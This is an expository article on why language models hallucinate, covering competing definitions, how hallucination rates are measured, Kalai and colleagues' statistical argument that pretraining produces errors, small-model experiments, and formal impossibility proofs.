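# Why language models still hallucinate, and whether training can stop it

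## What hallucination and overconfidence mean, and how they are counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some are false, and the false ones read just like the true ones. Researchers call such a false statement a hallucination. It can arise in at least two quite different ways.

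In one kind of hallucination, the model makes up a fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a small trial from May 2025 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, attributed to Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007, and all the titles and years were wrong.

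The other is a misread document. In December 2024 the BBC gave four AI assistants access to its website, which it normally blocks to chatbots, to test them on the news. Perplexity misquoted BBC News in an answer about the Middle East, saying that Iran initially showed "restraint" and describing Israel's actions as "aggressive". Harvard's Nieman Lab reports that, in the same study, 13% of the quotations credited to BBC articles either differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article. A document with Kalai's birthday in it might have prevented the invented dates, but the assistants misquoted the BBC even though they had access to its articles.

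### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. If the model has the relevant text and states something the text does not support, the error is a misinterpretation. A model is overconfident if, across its answers as a whole, it expresses more certainty than its accuracy warrants.

An older distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the text the model is given. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and has only one D. Extrinsic hallucinations go beyond the given text, but the term's meaning has changed. In research on summarisation, it covers statements that a reader cannot verify from the source, even if they are true. Kalai and colleagues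 use it for statements that contradict the training data or the outside world.

Researchers have long disagreed about what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a document, many authors came to use the word for any fluent falsehood. The same answer can therefore be a hallucination under one definition but not another. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the real world, but it is a hallucination under the summarisation definition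 because it contradicts the passage.

Liu and colleagues propose settling such cases by requiring every test to specify three things: a "reference world" that fixes what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer is then judged true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In a made-up example, an article reports that TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the revenue correctly but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations, which is false when the article is the reference world.

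This works well for counting hallucinations, and it would make many published figures easier to compare, but it does not settle the dispute. A claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts is labelled "unknown" rather than a hallucination, and a researcher on summarisation would still want to count it. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases in which training has taught a model to sound confident despite its uncertainty. Their formal test cannot identify these cases because it checks only the claims in the output, where a confident guess at someone's birthday looks the same as a misremembered date.

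In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" only for confident errors and classify hedged or withheld answers as expressed uncertainty. They make this distinction because a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" warns the reader to check the answer, while a flat "1912" does not. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish the two, but four said they had done so.

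Kim and colleagues re-ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two small models answering factual questions from memory. The seven methods that detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores, on average, to answers that already admitted doubt. A detector can therefore score well on a test by flagging answers that did not need flagging.

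The same paper divides confident errors into two kinds. An error is a "semantic illusion" if some paraphrase, changed instruction or changed sampling setting yields the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does. When Kim and colleagues asked for answers only, 62% of the questions that the models had failed were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Adding an instruction that permitted "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% but left semantic illusions nearly unchanged at 64%. These terms are no more settled than the older ones. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, uses "confabulation" for any gap that a system fills with something plausible, such as the one-device limit that a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented in 2025.

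A question counts as a semantic illusion if the model gets it right under at least one variant, so a lucky guess can be mistaken for stored knowledge. A single admission of doubt is enough to stop a question from counting as a confabulation, so the drop to 4% may overstate the improvement in actual use. The models were given no documents, so these shares don't measure misinterpretation.

### Terms for training and answering

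In pretraining, developers fit a model to a very large body of text, typically by training it to predict each next word. The text has no labels marking which statements are true. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant.

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers often use it to reduce hallucinations, among other aims.

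Reinforcement learning is a post-training method. The model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Under binary grading, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0.

In retrieval, a system searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Grounding is the broader practice of giving a model documents or search results and expecting it to base its answer on them.

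Calibration is how closely the confidence a model states or implies matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. It can still hallucinate if it presents those answers as plain fact.

Abstention is declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". The share of questions that a model does attempt is its coverage.

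### Four figures from one test

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly and abstains on the other 20, so its coverage is 80%. At least four percentages describe this result, and researchers have published more than one of them as the "hallucination rate".

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% | How often does a question get a right answer? |
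| Wrong answers among all questions | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% | How often does a question get a false answer? |
| Error rate among answers | 20 ÷ 80 | 25% | Given that the model has answered, how likely is the answer to be wrong? |
| AA hallucination rate | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% | When the model does not give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? |

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the 25% figure, while a company estimating how many of its customers' questions will get a false answer needs the 20% figure. Accuracy helps neither of them much, because it doesn't show how the other 40 questions split between errors and abstentions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models that had nearly the same accuracy on one test, 24% and 22%, although the first got 75% of the questions wrong and the second 26%.

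The fourth figure takes its name from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Its researchers Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions to models that had no documents or web access, with the instruction that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model sorted the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. A reply of "25" where the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8 counts as partially correct. With *i* incorrect replies, *p* partially correct ones and *a* abstentions, the hallucination rate is

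*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, keeps this formula.

The AA hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, which is why The Decoder, a technology news site, reads a high rate as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. That is broadly right, but the rate can also rise when a model improves. If developers taught the example model the answers to 15 of the 20 questions on which it abstained, it would have 75 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 5 abstentions. No answer would have got worse, and the error rate among its answers would fall from 25% to 21%, but its AA hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 80%.

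Jackson and colleagues also report a net index, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for an incorrect one, and scales the average to run from −100 to 100. The example model scores 40. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if *p* is above one half. This break-even probability is the confidence threshold. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, the threshold is *k*/(1 + *k*), so a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%. Under binary grading *k* is 0, so the threshold is also 0, and even a guessed birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

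Published rates of 1% and 60% can both be correct, even for one model on one test. If a model gets 295 of 300 easier questions right, gets 3 wrong and abstains on 2, its wrong answers are 1% of all questions. Its AA hallucination rate is 60%, because it answered 3 of the 5 questions it didn't get right. The better a model does on a test, the further apart the two figures can be. They are closer on hard questions. Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 64% for Grok 4, with an accuracy of 39%, which means it also answered about 39% of all questions wrong.

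The error rate also depends on whether one counts whole answers or single statements. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and its members, journalists judged more than 3,000 whole answers about the news and found major accuracy issues in a fifth of them. A long answer has more chances to be wrong than a one-word reply. If an answer makes 20 statements, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that it contains at least one falsehood is about a third.

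### What it would mean to eliminate hallucinations

"Eliminating" hallucination may mean making no false statements, however few questions the model answers. This is trivial to achieve because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model would be useless, but it would score 0 on the net index of Jackson and colleagues, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

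The harder sense is zero false statements at useful coverage. The coverage needed depends on the job, but a natural standard is that the model keeps the right answers it already gives. For the example model, that means 60 right answers, none wrong and 40 abstentions. To meet this standard, the model needs a signal that separates the 20 wrong answers from the 60 right ones before it gives them. If the 20 wrong answers carry the same confidence as 20 of the right ones, withholding both groups removes every error but also a third of the right answers.

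OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. It also says accuracy will never reach 100%, because no one could determine the answers to some real questions. These claims are consistent, but neither shows that a model can abstain on only the questions it would get wrong.

Abstaining avoids false statements but can leave a task undone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that has to submit a form on a web page but whose internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the program is well calibrated, it will report that it is unsure how to proceed, and the form will remain unsent. Retrieval can supply missing facts and so let a model answer more questions, but Liu and colleagues expect that even with perfect retrieval models may still misinterpret what they are given. A model that reads documents therefore has to leave out what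 the text does not support and still answer the questions that the text settles.

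## The statistical argument that pretraining produces errors

In the 2025 OpenAI paper that reported the birthday trial, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang derive a minimum error rate for a base model trained only on true documents. Their result implies that a base model can make false statements even if its training text contains none. Real training data contains mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to push the rate higher.

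A model can avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know" or, if the training data is true, by reciting a random training document. Any proof that pretraining produces errors has to explain why it produces neither of these models. Pretraining fits a model to the whole distribution of text, including documents the model has not seen, and both of these models fit that distribution badly.

### From judging statements to generating them

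The proof links generation to an easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. A classifier has to label each statement as valid or an error. Half the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and the other half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random. Random guessing gets half the items wrong on average.

Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors. The rule is to accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. For any base model and any error-free training distribution,

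err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model gets wrong when it serves as a classifier.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a gap between two shares: the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold, and the share of text from the training distribution that does.

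The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Suppose the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|E|. As a classifier, it wrongly accepts that statement, which adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. As a generator, it produces the statement with probability above 1/|E|, which adds at least twice as much to err.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. The model's output must fall below the threshold as often as text from the training distribution does, to within δ. There are only |V| true statements, and the model assigns each one below the threshold a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can account for very little of this output and the rest must be errors.

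A made-up example with 1,000 people, each equally likely to come up, shows the size of the terms. Statements of the form "X was born on this date" include 1,000 true ones and 364,000 false ones. The training text gives the birthdays of 800 of these people, and the model has memorised them, so it assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to each of those 800 true statements. For each of the other 200 people, the model spreads the same 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000.

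As a classifier, this model rejects the 200 true statements about unfamiliar people. These statements make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The ratio |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, and δ is zero because 80% of both the model's output and the true text lies above the threshold. The bound is therefore 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of its statements are about unfamiliar people and only one in 365 of those gives the right date.

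### Why training keeps δ small

The model in this example could avoid every error by generating text only about the 800 people whose facts it has learned. All of its output would then lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of the true text. That would make δ 20% and push the bound below zero. So the argument works only if pretraining keeps δ small.

Kalai and colleagues show why δ should be small after pretraining. Pretraining normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over text *x* from the training distribution, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*. They consider multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* is the share of the model's output above the threshold minus the share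 of true text above it, and δ is the size of that slope. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum.

If the model in the birthday example gave 90% of its output to the 800 familiar people and 10% to the rest, its error rate would be about 10% instead of 20%. But the part of the loss that depends on this split would be 0.545, compared with 0.500 for the 80/20 split that matches the true text. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model towards the 80/20 split, which produces twice as many errors.

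The loss in this argument is an average over new text from the training distribution. A model trained repeatedly on the same documents could achieve low loss on them but become badly calibrated on other text, and the argument would then no longer apply.

A small δ is a weak requirement because δ measures calibration at only one cut-off, whereas full calibration requires a match at every level of confidence. Even a model that knows nothing and gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4 as evidence that real base models also meet stricter tests. Before reinforcement learning, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right.

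### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

The general bound doesn't specify how large err_iiv is, but Kalai and colleagues can estimate it from the training data for some facts. Their 2025 result extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) by adding prompts and the option to answer "I don't know".

In the newer version, each prompt has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. The training text sometimes gives the correct answer and sometimes "I don't know", but never a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts, with birthdays as their standard example, because no pattern in other facts helps a model predict them.

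A singleton is a prompt that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, two of the three facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20%. The paper's introduction describes the rate more loosely, as the share of birthday facts that appear once.

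The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from a model's training data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who had the idea, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If you remove one example from a sample, the remaining examples lack its fact only if that fact was a singleton. The share of singletons therefore shows how often one more example would have added a new fact, which is a good estimate of how often the next one will.

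So a model with a good memory can get the singletons themselves right. It errs on facts that never appeared in the training data, and the singletons only indicate how common such facts are.

For these unseen facts, Kalai and colleagues use a neat trick. The training data holds no information about the answer, so one can imagine nature choosing the answer after training has ended. Whatever the model's probabilities are, its Is-It-Valid verdicts on such a fact are then wrong half the time on average. Doubling that, as the general bound does, gives the whole probability of meeting an unseen fact. With a probability of at least 99%,

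err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term with *N* covers bad luck in the sample. It shrinks as the training data grows.

There is also an upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient learning method that memorises every answer it has seen. On other prompts it abstains as often as the training text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with a probability of at least 99% its error rate is at most

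sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√*N*,

with |E| here the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt. This ceiling applies to that method, and a worse model can err more often.

For birthdays in a fixed format, |E| is 364 for every person. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the two formulas give these figures:

| Training examples (*N*) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none (below zero) | 24.1% |
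| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

At 100 million examples the bounds almost meet, so a calibrated model that learns as well as possible should get about a fifth of these questions wrong. At 1 million the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, because the proof must allow for a less reliable sample. The singleton rate is the same in every row, so the lower minimum doesn't mean that models make fewer errors with less data.

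The calculation also shows why learning to write "I don't know" during pretraining doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as the people who wrote its training text. If people who write about birthdays rarely say that they don't know one, the model will rarely abstain either, even when the training text never mentions the person.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper that *Nature* published in May, still traces the first pressure towards hallucination to pretraining. Its supplement again starts the proof of the arbitrary-facts result from the Good–Turing estimate.

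### Errors that have other causes

A model can also fail on questions that have a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues first consider models that cannot represent the task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so each ending gets the same probability after either prompt. If the prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

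Letter-counting errors look like a milder case of the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 processes "DEEPSEEK" in pieces such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts the Ds correctly. Kalai and colleagues infer that R1 is the better model for this task, assuming the two had similar training data. Writing out the reasoning can therefore fix this kind of error, but it would not help a model give a birthday that was missing from its training data.

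Some questions have answers that are too hard to compute. Suppose a prompt asks for a message to be decrypted, and no efficient method can break the code without the key, even for someone who knows exactly how the code works. A calibrated model that answers anyway must nearly always be wrong. If there are a million possible messages and at least 49.5% of the model's Is-It-Valid verdicts are wrong, where chance would give 50%, its error rate must be at least about 99%.

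The paper discusses two other causes informally. The first is distribution shift, which occurs when prompts differ from the training data. For example, a model trained mostly on comparisons between objects of different weights may wrongly answer "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" The second is errors in the training data, such as misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which a base model can repeat. Post-training reduces some of these errors.

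Limited memory may be another cause of errors. The upper bound does not account for it, because the method behind that bound stores every answer it has seen. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from the best use of limited storage, using a theorem about membership testing (deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set). A model that had to compress its facts could then make errors even about facts in its training data, and the singleton rate would not account for those errors.

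### Tests on small models

The training data of commercial models is rarely public, so researchers cannot easily compute their singleton rates. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead built training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They call a fact that appears once a monofact.

Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 rows and had it generate 10,000 more. They counted a generated row as a hallucination if it was not among the true rows. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

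That confirms the direction of the effect but not its size, because a perfectly calibrated model should have ended near 100%. Miscalibration also rose with the share of monofacts, and greater miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the theory predicts. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied considerably between models and datasets, and they used the bound as a guide without checking it strictly.

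Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date, a home town and an employer. Training sets with fewer monofacts again led to fewer hallucinations. In a more telling test, they held the monofact rate at 27.65% and tried to worsen the calibration of one of the models, T5-small, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Miscalibration rose and hallucinations fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same as before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but hallucinations stayed high.

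This is what the theory predicts if avoiding errors requires a larger δ. Miao and Kearns think the repeated facts shift the model's output towards things it has learned well and away from doubtful ones, much as the birthday model could limit its output to its 800 familiar people. Errors may therefore have fallen partly because the output covers a narrower range.

The remedy had mixed results in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Repetition in the first stage reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, but repetition in the last stage increased them. The published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Tech", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala. The test was therefore less independent of the theory's originators than it might seem, though this does not undermine the measurements.

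### Can a model escape by giving up calibration?

The experiments with repeated facts suggest that a badly calibrated model can hallucinate less. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether giving up calibration is enough. They work in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where a model makes statements without a prompt, and measure how often it says something not in its training data, which they call the innovation rate.

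The proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that the training data gives no reason to think any unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, almost all of it therefore falls on false ones, and if it concentrates its probability on a single unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false. If the number of true statements is at most one ten-thousandth of the number of unseen ones, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the unseen statements the model generates are false. Poor calibration reduces these errors only if it makes the model generate fewer unseen statements.

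Das and Srivastava also tested the link on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The models' innovation rates closely tracked the hallucination rates given by human judges and four language models. But the judges only decided whether a generated text could be a review. The test shows that unfamiliar word sequences are often garbled, but it does not show that they state false facts.

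### How arbitrary are real facts?

The assumption that nothing favours one unseen statement over another fits birthdays well but many other facts badly. Kalai and Vempala set aside what they called systematic facts, which follow from rules. For example, a model can learn to compare 2.345754 with 8.754 without having seen those two numbers together.

Much of what people ask about falls somewhere in between. The three chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation could easily have guessed its subject from his other work, but not its exact wording. The real title, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001, is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. ChatGPT named the right university, missed the year by one and produced a title about online algorithms and machine learning.

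Partial knowledge of this kind weakens the arbitrary-facts result. The general bound still holds, but a model that can rule out some wrong answers does better than chance at Is-It-Valid, so the minimum error rate drops. The bound also depends on the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, |E| is 1, so the term 2/|E| alone removes the lower bound, and a model that guesses will be right about half the time.

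*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) takes this objection furthest. The paper notes that if every unseen statement were equally unlikely to be true, a model could make a scientific discovery only by extraordinary luck. It therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If a quarter of the frontier statements a model proposes are true, the model makes one discovery for every three errors.

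Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, by training them to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The models found more new materials when a larger share of the training examples came from chemical systems that appeared only once. When the test materials came from the same database snapshot as the training set, gpt-oss-20b's hallucinations rose along with its discoveries. Some of those hallucinations may have been sound proposals, because the researchers counted only exact matches with a recorded material as correct. Repeating the training data three or five times worsened calibration most when single appearances were common, and the gain in discoveries disappeared.

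So a high singleton rate is partly a defect in the data, but it also means that the data's source has more left to find. A developer who removes rare facts to reduce hallucination may lose some of the model's useful guesses.

The division between rules and arbitrary facts also shows up in programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests 17 models on requests for code that should be impossible to write. Some requests are impossible in theory, and others involve things that sound plausible but don't exist. On the theoretical impossibilities, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 32% for those with 80 billion or more. On the plausible inventions, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The largest models still went along with invented software packages for two programming languages on 85% of prompts. We would expect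 this pattern if scale helps models learn rules much more than it helps them learn arbitrary names. The evidence is indirect because the study compares models by size, not by how often facts appeared in their training data.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) provides weak evidence against the theory that rarity in training data drives hallucination. It asks models for the code numbers of medical concepts. If the theory is right, rare concepts should produce many more false codes, but the correlation between a concept's frequency and hallucination was −0.039, which is statistically significant but close to zero. The evidence is weak because the frequencies come from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a disease can be common in hospital notes while its code number is rare on the web.

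### What more data does to the singleton rate

If facts formed a fixed list and each came up equally often, more data would soon solve the problem. With a million people and a million mentions of birthdays, about 37% of the mentions would be singletons. With five million mentions, under 1% would be.

Real text is much more uneven. A few people come up constantly and a great many hardly ever do, which is why Miao and Kearns drew their frequencies from a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose a fact's frequency is proportional to 1/*r*^1.5, where *r* is its rank, so that the hundredth most common fact appears a thousandth as often as the first. The probability of meeting an unseen fact then shrinks roughly with the cube root of the amount of data, so halving that probability takes about eight times as much text. New text also brings new people, products and events, so the list of facts keeps growing.

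The singleton rate of a real corpus is also hard to interpret. The theorem assumes that training examples are independent draws, but websites copy one another. If thirty sites reprint one obituary, its facts look common even though they come from a single source. Developers often remove such duplicates before training, but the cleaned corpus is no longer a random sample. The 20% in the birthday example is therefore best read as an illustration, and Kalai and colleagues do not present it as a measurement of any model's training data.

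### Base models and assistants

Changing a model's architecture would not remove this source of error. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't rely on any property of the transformer, the design behind current language models, or on predicting one word at a time. It requires only that the model fit the distribution of its training text with a small δ.

Assistants go through post-training, which often optimises something other than cross-entropy. The proof does not guarantee that δ stays small after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training could teach an assistant to abstain on birthdays it has never seen, or to guess more readily than its base model did. The 18% minimum in the birthday example does not apply in either case.

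## The proofs that errors cannot reach zero, and their premises

Several other papers claim limits that do not depend on calibration, so they could apply to assistants as well as base models. The papers define hallucination quite differently, and some count a refusal to answer as an error.

### A truth function built to disagree

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a proof that covers every computable model, meaning any model whose output a computer program could finish calculating for every input. The proof assumes a ground truth function that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. The paper defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

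The proof uses diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with an imaginary table of answers, with a row for every model and a column for every possible question. It then goes down the diagonal and, for each question, chooses a truth that differs from the answer in that cell. In this made-up corner of the table, all answers are numbers, and the truth is the diagonal answer plus 1.

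| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 | **6** | 10 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | **9** |
| Truth | 5 | 7 | 10 |

Model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. If the table continues forever, every model in it makes at least one error. More training does not prevent this, because each stage of a model's training has its own row.

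A single error per model might not matter, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction. For each question, they choose a correct answer that differs from the answers of all the models down to the diagonal. The correct answer to question 2 must differ from both 7 and 6, and the correct answer to question 3 from 2, 10 and 9. Model A is now wrong on every question and model B on every question from the second onwards. The pattern continues down the table, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

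The weak point is that the proof takes any list of models and then constructs a truth function that none of them matches. It gives no reason to think that the truth about birthdays or chemistry is such a function. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real world. We don't find this convincing, because people rarely ask a model about a function constructed from the model's own answers.

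They also give more natural examples of tasks that need more computation than the model can perform. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet means writing 2ⁿ strings, which is over a million when *n* is 20. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input cannot finish this task for large *n*. It could still avoid a false answer by saying the list is too long.

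It is unclear whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination in the proof. Under the formal definition, it does whenever the ground truth is something else. But in their discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that once a model answers a question outside its training data, some truth function makes the answer wrong. This also applies to answers that are correct in the real world. For example, "Paris" is wrong in a formal world where the capital of France is Lyon.

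The proof sets no minimum error rate, because it doesn't consider how often people ask each question. Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem for individual models does not apply to models with external knowledge or tools, which can supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. This exemption makes sense for a database of facts but less sense for a calculator, because a model combined with a fixed program is still a computable function, so the diagonal construction applies to it too.

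### Breadth against validity

A second group of proofs concerns whether a model can state only truths and still be able to state all of them. The first result, in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), was positive. In the paper, a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings, which can stand for the set of all true statements. An adversary picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the algorithm must produce a new one, without being told whether its output is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm works for every such list, producing only valid strings after some finite number of examples.

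The algorithm succeeds by becoming more cautious, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains. At each step *n*, it forms a sequence of candidate languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before. It then generates from the last language in the sequence that is among the first *n* candidates on the list. Eventually the true language is in the sequence, and every language after it is a subset of it, so the output belongs to the true language. But the output may come from a smaller and smaller part of that language.

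Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm must give up breadth in this way. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also took up the question. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that it must for most collections of candidate languages. In their terms, a model has breadth if it can produce every valid string outside its training data, and it is consistent if it produces only such strings.

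A simplified version of an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows the difficulty. Suppose the valid strings are either all the integers or all the integers from some cut-off upwards. A model can always stay valid by outputting a number larger than any it has seen, but it will then never output a new negative number. To have breadth as well, it must determine whether there is a cut-off and, if so, where it is.

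Suppose a model always finds the cut-off if there is one. An adversary can reveal the numbers from −1 upwards until the model settles on −1 as the cut-off, then reveal −2 and continue until the model settles on −2, and so on forever. The adversary eventually reveals every integer, so there is no cut-off, yet the model keeps settling on one and excluding nearly all the negative numbers.

The general proof rests on older work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, who showed that for most collections of languages, no algorithm can identify the true language from valid examples alone. If a model's possible outputs were exactly the valid strings, one could identify the language by checking which strings the model can produce, which would contradict Gold and Angluin's result. This check is possible for any system that generates text one piece at a time, so the theorem covers current language models. Kalavasis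 and colleagues say the theorem also covers a model connected to a code interpreter, because a single program can simulate both.

Even if a model is allowed to miss finitely many valid strings, it cannot keep its outputs valid if its range of outputs eventually stops changing. Hallucination can be avoided if the demand for breadth is relaxed further. Kalavasis and colleagues cite later work by Kleinberg and Wei, whose algorithm eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a non-trivial fraction of the language.

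In this setting, abstaining means leaving strings out of the model's range. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. Their theorem therefore concerns zero errors at complete breadth, which is far more breadth than most users need. A model could leave out infinitely many true statements and still answer every question anyone will ask it.

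The theorem also treats a model as inconsistent if it could produce even one invalid string, however unlikely. A standard language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string a nonzero probability, so it would fail this test even if it made only one error in a trillion outputs.

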